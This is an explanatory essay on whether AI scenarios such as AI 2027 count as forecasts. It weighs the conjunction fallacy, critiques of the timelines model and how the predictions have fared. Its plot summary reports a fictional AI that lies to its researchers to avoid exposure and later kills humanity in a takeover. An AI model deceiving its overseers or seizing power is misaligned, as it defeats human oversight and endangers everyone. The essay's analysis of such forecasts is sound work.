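# Are AI scenarios such as AI 2027 forecasts or fiction?

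## What would make a story about the future a forecast

Some of the best-known writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is written as stories. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that surpasses people, then branches into two endings, one of them fatal to humanity. "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes an AI takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes parables and a takeover story alongside its arguments.

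Readers disagree about whether AI scenarios are forecasts or fiction, most sharply over *AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, written by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, says on its opening page, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied by calling it "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. A scenario describes, step by step, one way the future could go. A forecast is a claim about the future that is specific enough to score later, ideally with a probability attached. A scenario can contain dozens of forecasts or none. A parable is an invented story that makes a general point, and its teller does not claim that its events will happen.

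Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored precisely, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

### Why planners write several futures

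Scenario planning began in nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, worked through how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. No such war had happened, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate from. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack took up the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where planners gave managers contrasting stories about the energy market. One story included a sharp rise in oil prices, which happened in late 1973. The episode made the method famous, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than its reputation suggests. When a team writes several contrasting futures, one of them will often resemble what happens, and without probabilities nobody can tell whether the team was skilled or just covered many possibilities.

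But most scenario planners are not trying to predict the future. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes scenario planning as a family of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. A plan that works only in the future its makers expect is fragile, and testing it against one story would not reveal that. Many planners also doubt that there are probabilities to find. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) says scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything except plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds.

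The British government's current set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), illustrates this method. For the original version, officials chose five important and highly uncertain factors, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Discarding the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adds a sixth factor, the displacement of workers, and again has five stories. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems (AIs whose goals differ from those their makers intended) pose severe risks.

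The officials call these stories tools, "not predictions", and treat their likelihood as outside the scope of the work. They also leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each one. They expect the real future to mix elements of all five, so nothing that happens by 2030 could show any one story to be wrong. The document's forecasts are in a separate list of findings. One is that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay highly concentrated.

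CFG, a European think tank, built its own AI scenarios in a similar way. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, then sorted and grouped the 512 possible combinations of answers into about ten types. CFG also declines to call the result predictive. It lists an earlier story by Kokotajlo, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), among its models, and notes that the story is unusual in being a single detailed timeline. *AI 2027* also follows a single path, apart from a fork near the end, and its authors offer that path as their best guess.

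Planners have some reason to be wary of predictions about AI. When Convergence Analysis reviewed the record, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, not far from the score for always answering 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116. The reviewers therefore advise officials to use forecasts as material for scenarios. They point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

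This advice mostly postpones the question of likelihood. No government can prepare equally for everything, and Convergence Analysis concedes that when a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, someone has to decide which group is more likely. For this reason, Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed combining the two approaches in their article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic said that scenario planning was partly a reaction to the 1950s faith that careful modeling could reveal the future, and that some of its practitioners make the opposite mistake and talk as if nothing about the future could be known.

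### What detail costs

A story meant to be predictive is subject to the conjunction rule of elementary probability, which is that several events are never more likely to happen together than any one of them is alone. Every future that contains both A and B also contains A, so adding B to the story can rule out some of the futures that match it but can't add any.

The probability of a story falls quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% per step it is 35%, and even at 95% it is only 60%. The steps need not be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps as given. Marcus bases part of his critique of *AI 2027* on this kind of multiplication.

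The 11% is the probability of one path, and many other paths can lead to the same ending. Showing that a detailed story is unlikely therefore does not show that its conclusion is unlikely. Suppose that half of the futures that leave the path still reach the same ending by another route. The ending then has a probability of 0.107 + 0.5 × 0.893, or about 55%, five times that of the path. A step that comes late may also delay the ending without preventing it. A step-by-step account of AI progress stalling over the next three years, with names and dates, would be improbable for the same reason.

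### Why detail persuades anyway

Readers often judge a story more probable when it has more detail, although by the conjunction rule added detail can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Both groups used a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

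The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely, although it could not be likelier than the break alone. A second pair of questions showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with averages of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman also put such questions to 245 students, who gave a probability of 2.2% to a North American flood that drowns more than a thousand people and 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

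In their explanation, when a cause is mentioned, people naturally ask an easier question, which is how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. The answer is fairly high, and it raises people's estimate of the chance that both events happen.

One objection is that each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, and the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a route that the first had overlooked. In that case, nobody made an error of logic. This may explain some of the gap in Istanbul, but it cannot explain the cases where people saw both options side by side. In one of these, 58% of 115 students said that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

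The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer argued many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own figures partly support this. In the health survey problem, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages, but 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The weakness is real, but rewording the question reduces it. A reader of a scenario can use the same method by imagining a hundred futures and counting how many remain after each step.

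Tversky and Kahneman studied how one story affects a reader, while Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined how working through many affects experts, an exercise that scenario consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had political experts imagine a range of ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the various outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, because each possibility now seemed more likely.

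The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Accuracy fell most among "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, when they worked on their own specialty. Elsewhere in the book, foxes predict better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs' impatience with odd hypotheticals protected them. The finding applies to sets of contrasting scenarios as much as to single stories, at least when nobody adjusts the probabilities to sum to 100% at the end.

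In 2007 Yudkowsky used this research to warn against arguing from stories. His essay "Conjunction Fallacy" describes the Istanbul experiment. In a companion essay, "Burdensome Details", he advised readers to feel each added detail as a burden on the story, because each one needs its own evidence, however much it makes the story more coherent.

"The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", from the same year, goes further. Yudkowsky objected that people start discussions of AI from films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were past cases to learn from. A writer chose the events in a film, so they are evidence about the writer. A storyteller also has to pick one outcome at each point in the plot, while an analyst can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky thought films do harm even though few people would cite one as proof, because they determine which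 possibilities come to mind. That part of his argument also applies to a well-researched scenario, though such a scenario can offer evidence from outside the story.

### What a concrete story is good for

Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, but they allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, set bounds on estimates and establish that an outcome is feasible. Establishing feasibility matters in an argument about unprecedented events. If someone maintains that an event could not happen, one coherent path to it is enough to answer them, even if the path is unlikely, as long as every step is possible.

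Writing out the path can also show writers what they haven't thought through. A person can say "an AI might escape human control" without having considered where it would run or who would notice, but someone who narrates the escape has to decide. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole scenario in *AI 2027* led them to questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

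Specificity also helps critics. In the story, China has stolen the leading American company's most advanced AI by April 2027, and a reader who thinks the company's security would hold can dispute that particular event. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said on a podcast (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth having even when any particular one is improbable. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, encouraged criticism by offering $100 for an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. At least one skeptic responded with rival predictions. Lunt, who thought the scenario was far off the mark, published them in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because being right would not count unless they were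 on record.

The remaining advantage of concrete predictions, and the one most relevant to the word "forecast", is that people can check them later. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if they make concrete predictions and other people state their disagreements, everyone can evaluate years later who was right. This works only to the extent that they commit to what they wrote. They also describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures, and a writer who says that can count every correct prediction as a success and explain away the wrong ones by saying that a different possible future happened.

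### Four questions to put to each story

To be a forecast, a story must make dated claims that are definite enough to prove false. The exact wording of a claim can matter a great deal. The surveyed researchers' median answers to two questions were 69 years apart, though a casual reader might take the questions to be the same.

*Does it attach probabilities?* Without them, a reader cannot tell a confident prediction from a long shot that the author found interesting, and scoring the story at the end means little. The probabilities may be for single steps, the ending or the whole path, and the arithmetic above shows how much these can differ.

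A story about the future is more like a forecast if evidence shaped the plot than if the author chose evidence to fit it. Marcus suspects that *AI 2027* started from a nightmare scenario and was written to make it vivid. *AI 2027* says it was written one period at a time, without aiming for any particular ending. A fair test is whether different evidence would have changed the plot. If not, the charts and citations only illustrate the story.

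Whether a story about the future is a forecast depends partly on whether its authors stand by the path, only the ending, or neither. Someone telling a parable stands by neither, so it doesn't count against them if the events never occur. Someone who believes that many routes lead to the same disaster stands by the ending, so the failure of one route is only weak evidence against their view. The AI Futures Project takes a position in between, calling April 2027 the last point in its story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, also qualified its pace. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he presented it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that he saw about an 80% chance of events moving more slowly than in the story.

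## How AI 2027 was made, and whether its numbers support its story

In *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. Early in 2027 the agents take over the company's coding, and China steals a copy of the best one. Later that year OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI, which has developed goals of its own, has been lying to them about research that could expose it. China is only a few months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and by the end of 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The government comes to rely on it, robots build the industry it needs, and in 2030 it kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers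 and switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence they build obeys the committee, which mostly uses its power well.

### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the foreword to the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them engaging.

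The team wrote the race ending first. They added a second ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that they also tried to write a good ending in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, but could not make the politics realistic.

Choosing the most likely event at every step does not produce a likely story. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. The team therefore included some improbable events, and Lifland now thinks they should have included more. They tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as timing and whether the AIs would be misaligned, and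 then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The date in the title began as Kokotajlo's judgment. When the team started writing, 2027 was close to his median, the year by which he thought such AI was 50% likely to exist. He believed that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. By publication his median had moved later, but shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. The team kept 2027, which was still about their mode, the single most likely year. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a mode earlier than its median, so a person can consistently call 2027 the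 most likely year and still think such AI will probably arrive later.

The team published several research supplements with the story, which affected it in different ways. The forecast of computing power came early, and the team used it more or less directly in the plot. The list of goals that AIs might develop also came before the team chose one for the story. The takeoff forecast, about how quickly AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence, influenced the spacing of the milestones. But Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning, so the story's date did not come from a model.

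### Marcus's objections

Marcus argues that AI 2027 persuades through narrative technique. He quotes passages that read like a thriller and notes that the story often turns to politics where a technical explanation is needed. For example, readers learn about Agent-3, OpenBrain's third major model, partly through a briefing for the president. In the story, Agent-2 improves because data centers produce synthetic training data (examples made by AI) day and night. Marcus accepts that such data has helped with mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that it would help with questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the global economy, because nobody can check an invented answer.

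Marcus's broader complaint is that AI 2027 gives no mechanism by which each model leads to a better one. In one sense it does, since its AIs speed up the research that produces their successors. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the speedup for AI research is fourfold once the AIs can do all the coding, 25-fold once they surpass human researchers, and 2,000-fold at superintelligence. Marcus barely discusses this loop, which is central to the scenario's case. His complaint is stronger when applied to individual inventions. Agent-3 depends on "neuralese recurrence", a way for a model to reason in its own internal numbers instead of words, and naming the idea does not show that it will work by early 2027. No forecaster could be expected to supply the design, but without it the dates of the later models depend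 on the scenario's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Marcus also objects that *AI 2027* describes no alternative scenarios, though he acknowledges the second ending in a footnote. The two endings share everything up to the committee's decision, so they show what follows from different human choices, not from different speeds of AI progress. The AI Futures Project has since written other scenarios, including *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

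Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight conditions, gives each a 5% chance, and treats them as independent "for simplicity". The product is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that the chance of the story's ending is "indistinguishable from zero".

That result depends on the 5% figure and, just as much, on the number of conditions. Marcus calls 5% generous but doesn't estimate the probability of any particular condition. Eight conditions at 50% each would give 0.4%, at 80% they would give 17%, and at 90% they would give 43%. If he had grouped the same events into four conditions at 5% each, the answer would have been about 6 in a million, which is 160,000 times larger than his.

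Multiplying the original probabilities also treats the steps as independent, which is a poor assumption here. Lifland points out that if AI companies automate coding very soon, that would suggest AI progress takes less computing power and research than people expected. The remaining steps would then probably be quicker too, so an early success raises the chance of the next.

Marcus's calculation also covers only one exact path. It includes the story's last image, in which bioengineered creatures descended from humans sit in offices approving of whatever the AI does. Someone can worry about extinction without expecting those creatures, a theft by China, or a company with OpenBrain's lead.

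Yudkowsky warned about burdensome details in 2007 and later described the opposite mistake in *the multiple stage fallacy*, using an example from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump passed four, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

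Yudkowsky identified three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. First, they use the probability they would give each stage today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. This is hard, because someone surprised four times in a row ought to have changed their mind about a great deal. Second, they forget that other routes may lead to the same result. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities such as 95%, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. Marcus's calculation makes the first two errors, and his 5% is far more pessimistic than the cautious middling figures Yudkowsky had in mind.

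One election does not show that the method usually fails. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates Yudkowsky had criticized, defended the method. He said that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Marcus did not try to estimate the conditional probabilities, which is the hard part of the method.

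His point about delay holds even without the arithmetic. Agent-3 arrives about three months after Agent-2, and each late step delays everything after it, so errors in such a tight schedule mostly make its dates too early. He also correctly notes that the timelines supplement, which he calls thoughtful, supports at most the claim that AI could surpass human coders in 2027. The supplement contains no argument that such AI would then want to kill anyone.

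### The curve behind 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. In the story this happens in March 2027. The median estimates, which took into account factors outside the paper's models, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for a group of professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

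The simpler of their two models extends a measurement by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The measurement, called a time horizon, is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete at a set success rate. At 80% success, the best public model in early 2025 had a time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

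The remaining question was how fast the horizon would grow. METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 on, though with few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months in total.

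| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 | 45 |
| 15 | 8,192 hours (about 4 working years) | 35.7 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 262,144 hours (about 131 working years) | 39.5 | 90 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, when steady doubling would have brought it to only 256 hours. The shrinking schedule also reduces how much the date of a superhuman coder depends on the threshold chosen. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but AI reaches it less than eight months later on the shrinking schedule, compared with more than two years later under steady doubling. None of these figures include the further acceleration that the model assumes from AI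 speeding up AI research.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the starting horizon does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite. The time this takes is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, 0.1. The result is 45 months whether AI begins at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the horizon would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then one more month to become infinite.

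The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a much weaker AI would have a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve should move to the right. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example.

They also give two arguments that growth must eventually be faster than exponential. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must outpace steady doubling at some point. Second, later doublings should be easier because, they argue, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks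 mostly takes more of the same planning and error-correction that the AI already has.

These arguments support a bend but not a particular date for it. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032. At 15%, that would happen in September 2027. METR's measurements up to 2025 could not settle which figure was right, and the original model used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland later tried to check the figure by estimating how difficult different jumps in the horizon would be, then working out the rate his estimates implied. Each doubling came out about 7% shorter when he compared jumps of hours with jumps of weeks, and about 30% shorter when he compared weeks with years. He kept a single rate because he found no better formula that was as simple, and he told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's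 two big limitations.

Another part of the critique showed several curves drawn through the same measurements. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive anywhere from within a year to never. AI 2027's authors liked this section and said it would have fit well on their blog.

### Errors, corrections and the case for modeling anyway

The website carried a graph of time horizons rising up to 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later posted versions with results for new AI models added. The authors had drawn a simplified curve for the graph instead of using a run of the timelines model. They meant each doubling to be 15% easier than the last, and they set the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. They agreed that they should have used a real run or labeled the graph more clearly, and they later found a bug in the curve. In their defense, the curve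 rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical run, so comparing new results with it made their forecast look worse than comparing them with the model would have.

The second model, which Lifland and Jurkovic describe as more complex, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had scored both people and AIs. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the AI scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, sometime in 2026. But titotal found that instead of this result, the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The forecasters reply that they had printed these ranges and explained that they were adjusting the curve because early 2025 had brought no new record scores. They have since made the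 adjustment clearer. The lack of new records is a reason to expect later dates, but it does little to explain a range that begins in August 2025. Judgment is a legitimate input, but a reader who saw the fitted curve could easily have thought that the date came from the data.

The mistake with the largest effect was in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimated that research ran at 1.1 times normal speed in early 2025 and would run at 8.5 times normal speed with a superhuman coder. Halfway to that point, the figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error was found because titotal ran the model backward and got speeds below 1 for past years, which would mean that the AI tools of the time slowed research down. Correcting it made the median date nine months later.

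Peter Johnson, another critic, found further problems, and the project paid each critic $500. The fixes, along with a few small improvements by the authors, moved the median of the time-horizon model with Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors call this kind of revision normal in a young field and stress that 30% is still substantial. Both claims are fair, and a 30% chance is ample reason to prepare. But a model whose median moves by 27 months when outsiders check it could not justify setting the story in 2027 rather than 2029. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That month they also published a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about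 three to five years later than the old model had.

The deeper dispute is whether anyone should use such a model. According to titotal, people should base life decisions on a model only if it has strong theoretical support or a good record against data, and this one had neither. Titotal would rather people choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI 2027's authors answer that people cannot avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, is betting on the pace of AI whether or not they write down a number. The alternative to a model is intuition alone, and the authors think that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone." They add that plans meant to hold up under extreme uncertainty should also work if AI arrives soon.

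That argument works if people treat the model's output as one more piece of uncertain evidence, as the authors say they do. Writing the model down let strangers find a nine-month error, which they couldn't have done with a hunch. The argument works less well for readers who take a graph's precision as a measure of how much its makers know.

On the scenario's opening page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war that year would go. They say it is still worth attempting, just as the American military is right to game out a war over Taiwan. Officers who play such a game learn where their plans break, even if the war never happens. This is a strong reason to write a detailed scenario, but it would be as strong if the story took place in 2030. It doesn't support the choice of 2027, which depends on Kokotajlo's original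 judgment and on a curve whose most important number the authors chose largely by intuition.

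## How AI 2027's predictions have fared, and how readers took them

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI that runs year by year from 2022 to 2026. He based each year on his guess for the year before, and his team later used the same method for *AI 2027*. The story's success as a forecast is the best evidence that this method can produce good predictions, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite that success on the opening page of *AI 2027*.

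Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, which developers would then train to write notes while working out an answer, a method now called chain-of-thought reasoning. He expected training runs costing more than $100 million and enough revenue by 2023 to pay for them. He also predicted that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. He predicted the age of the AI assistant for 2026.

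He discussed his mistakes in an interview, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The biggest was predicting a surge of AI propaganda and censorship that would split the internet into ideological camps, each with its own technology. He also thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in math, coding and web research instead. And he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse.

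In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader graded 35 predictions the story made about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right: seven of nine for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were also too vague to grade firmly. The evaluator thought the prediction that hype would begin to fade in 2024 was among the worst, while a commenter thought it was exactly right.

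The evaluator had the impression that the technical claims did better than those about society. Nardo (December 2026) made this the main point of *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Forecasters who took trends on graphs seriously predicted AI's capabilities well, but no such graph exists for elections or diplomacy. The pattern has exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted export controls, which are a political event, and was wrong about the training of agents, which is a technical matter.

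People picked out this scenario after it had done well, and other 2021 stories about AI may have failed without anyone grading them. Alexander, introducing *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the team did not expect to get "as lucky as last time".

### The authors' grades for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept up with the story. If a change takes six months in the story and a year in reality, the multiplier is 0.5. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

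| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

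The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and AI 2027 predicted that it would reach 85% by the middle of that year. It had risen only 2.5 points by then, and was still only 81% at the end of the year.

The time horizon prediction has two grades because the team had published two curves. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but much slower than the erroneous curve on the graph the team had shared.

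Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average of the 15 would have been more favorable, at 75%, and their median is 84%.

AI 2027 also scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and that speedup drives the story's events in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year was close to what they had originally assumed for April, when the story begins.

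Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace, but some were easy to get right. For example, OpenBrain trains its AI to follow a written document of principles and rules. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that real companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. It also reports that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, not the predicted three to nine.

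If events after April 2025 moved at 65% of the story's speed, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. But the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and their February estimate, which accounted for that slowdown, was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Grades from outside

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, but they chose how to combine the numbers and judged whether events had matched the vaguer predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put progress roughly one month behind the scenario.

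In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published a wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He checked forecasts by several groups, and his own, against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems.

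Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. His evidence on its overall pace isn't independent, because it comes from the authors' August estimate that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. His comparison with other forecasters is more informative. It shows that the scenario overestimated the speed of progress by less than most people underestimated it. The comparison can't distinguish good judgment from a general habit of expecting fast progress, since that habit would also have done well in these 18 months.

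### Four statements about 2026

Several statements in the scenario's chapters on 2026 are definite enough to check. One is that in early 2026 OpenBrain is "making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". This was probably too early. The best evidence then available was about coding, which is only part of research, and the estimates varied widely. A METR study published in February found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April, the average answer was four times. In August, Kokotajlo himself estimated a factor of two. Research as a whole speeds up less than coding does, because experiments still take computer time.

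By November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which reports this estimate, concludes that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the story. The story has a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026, but that covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues count as about half of AI progress. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

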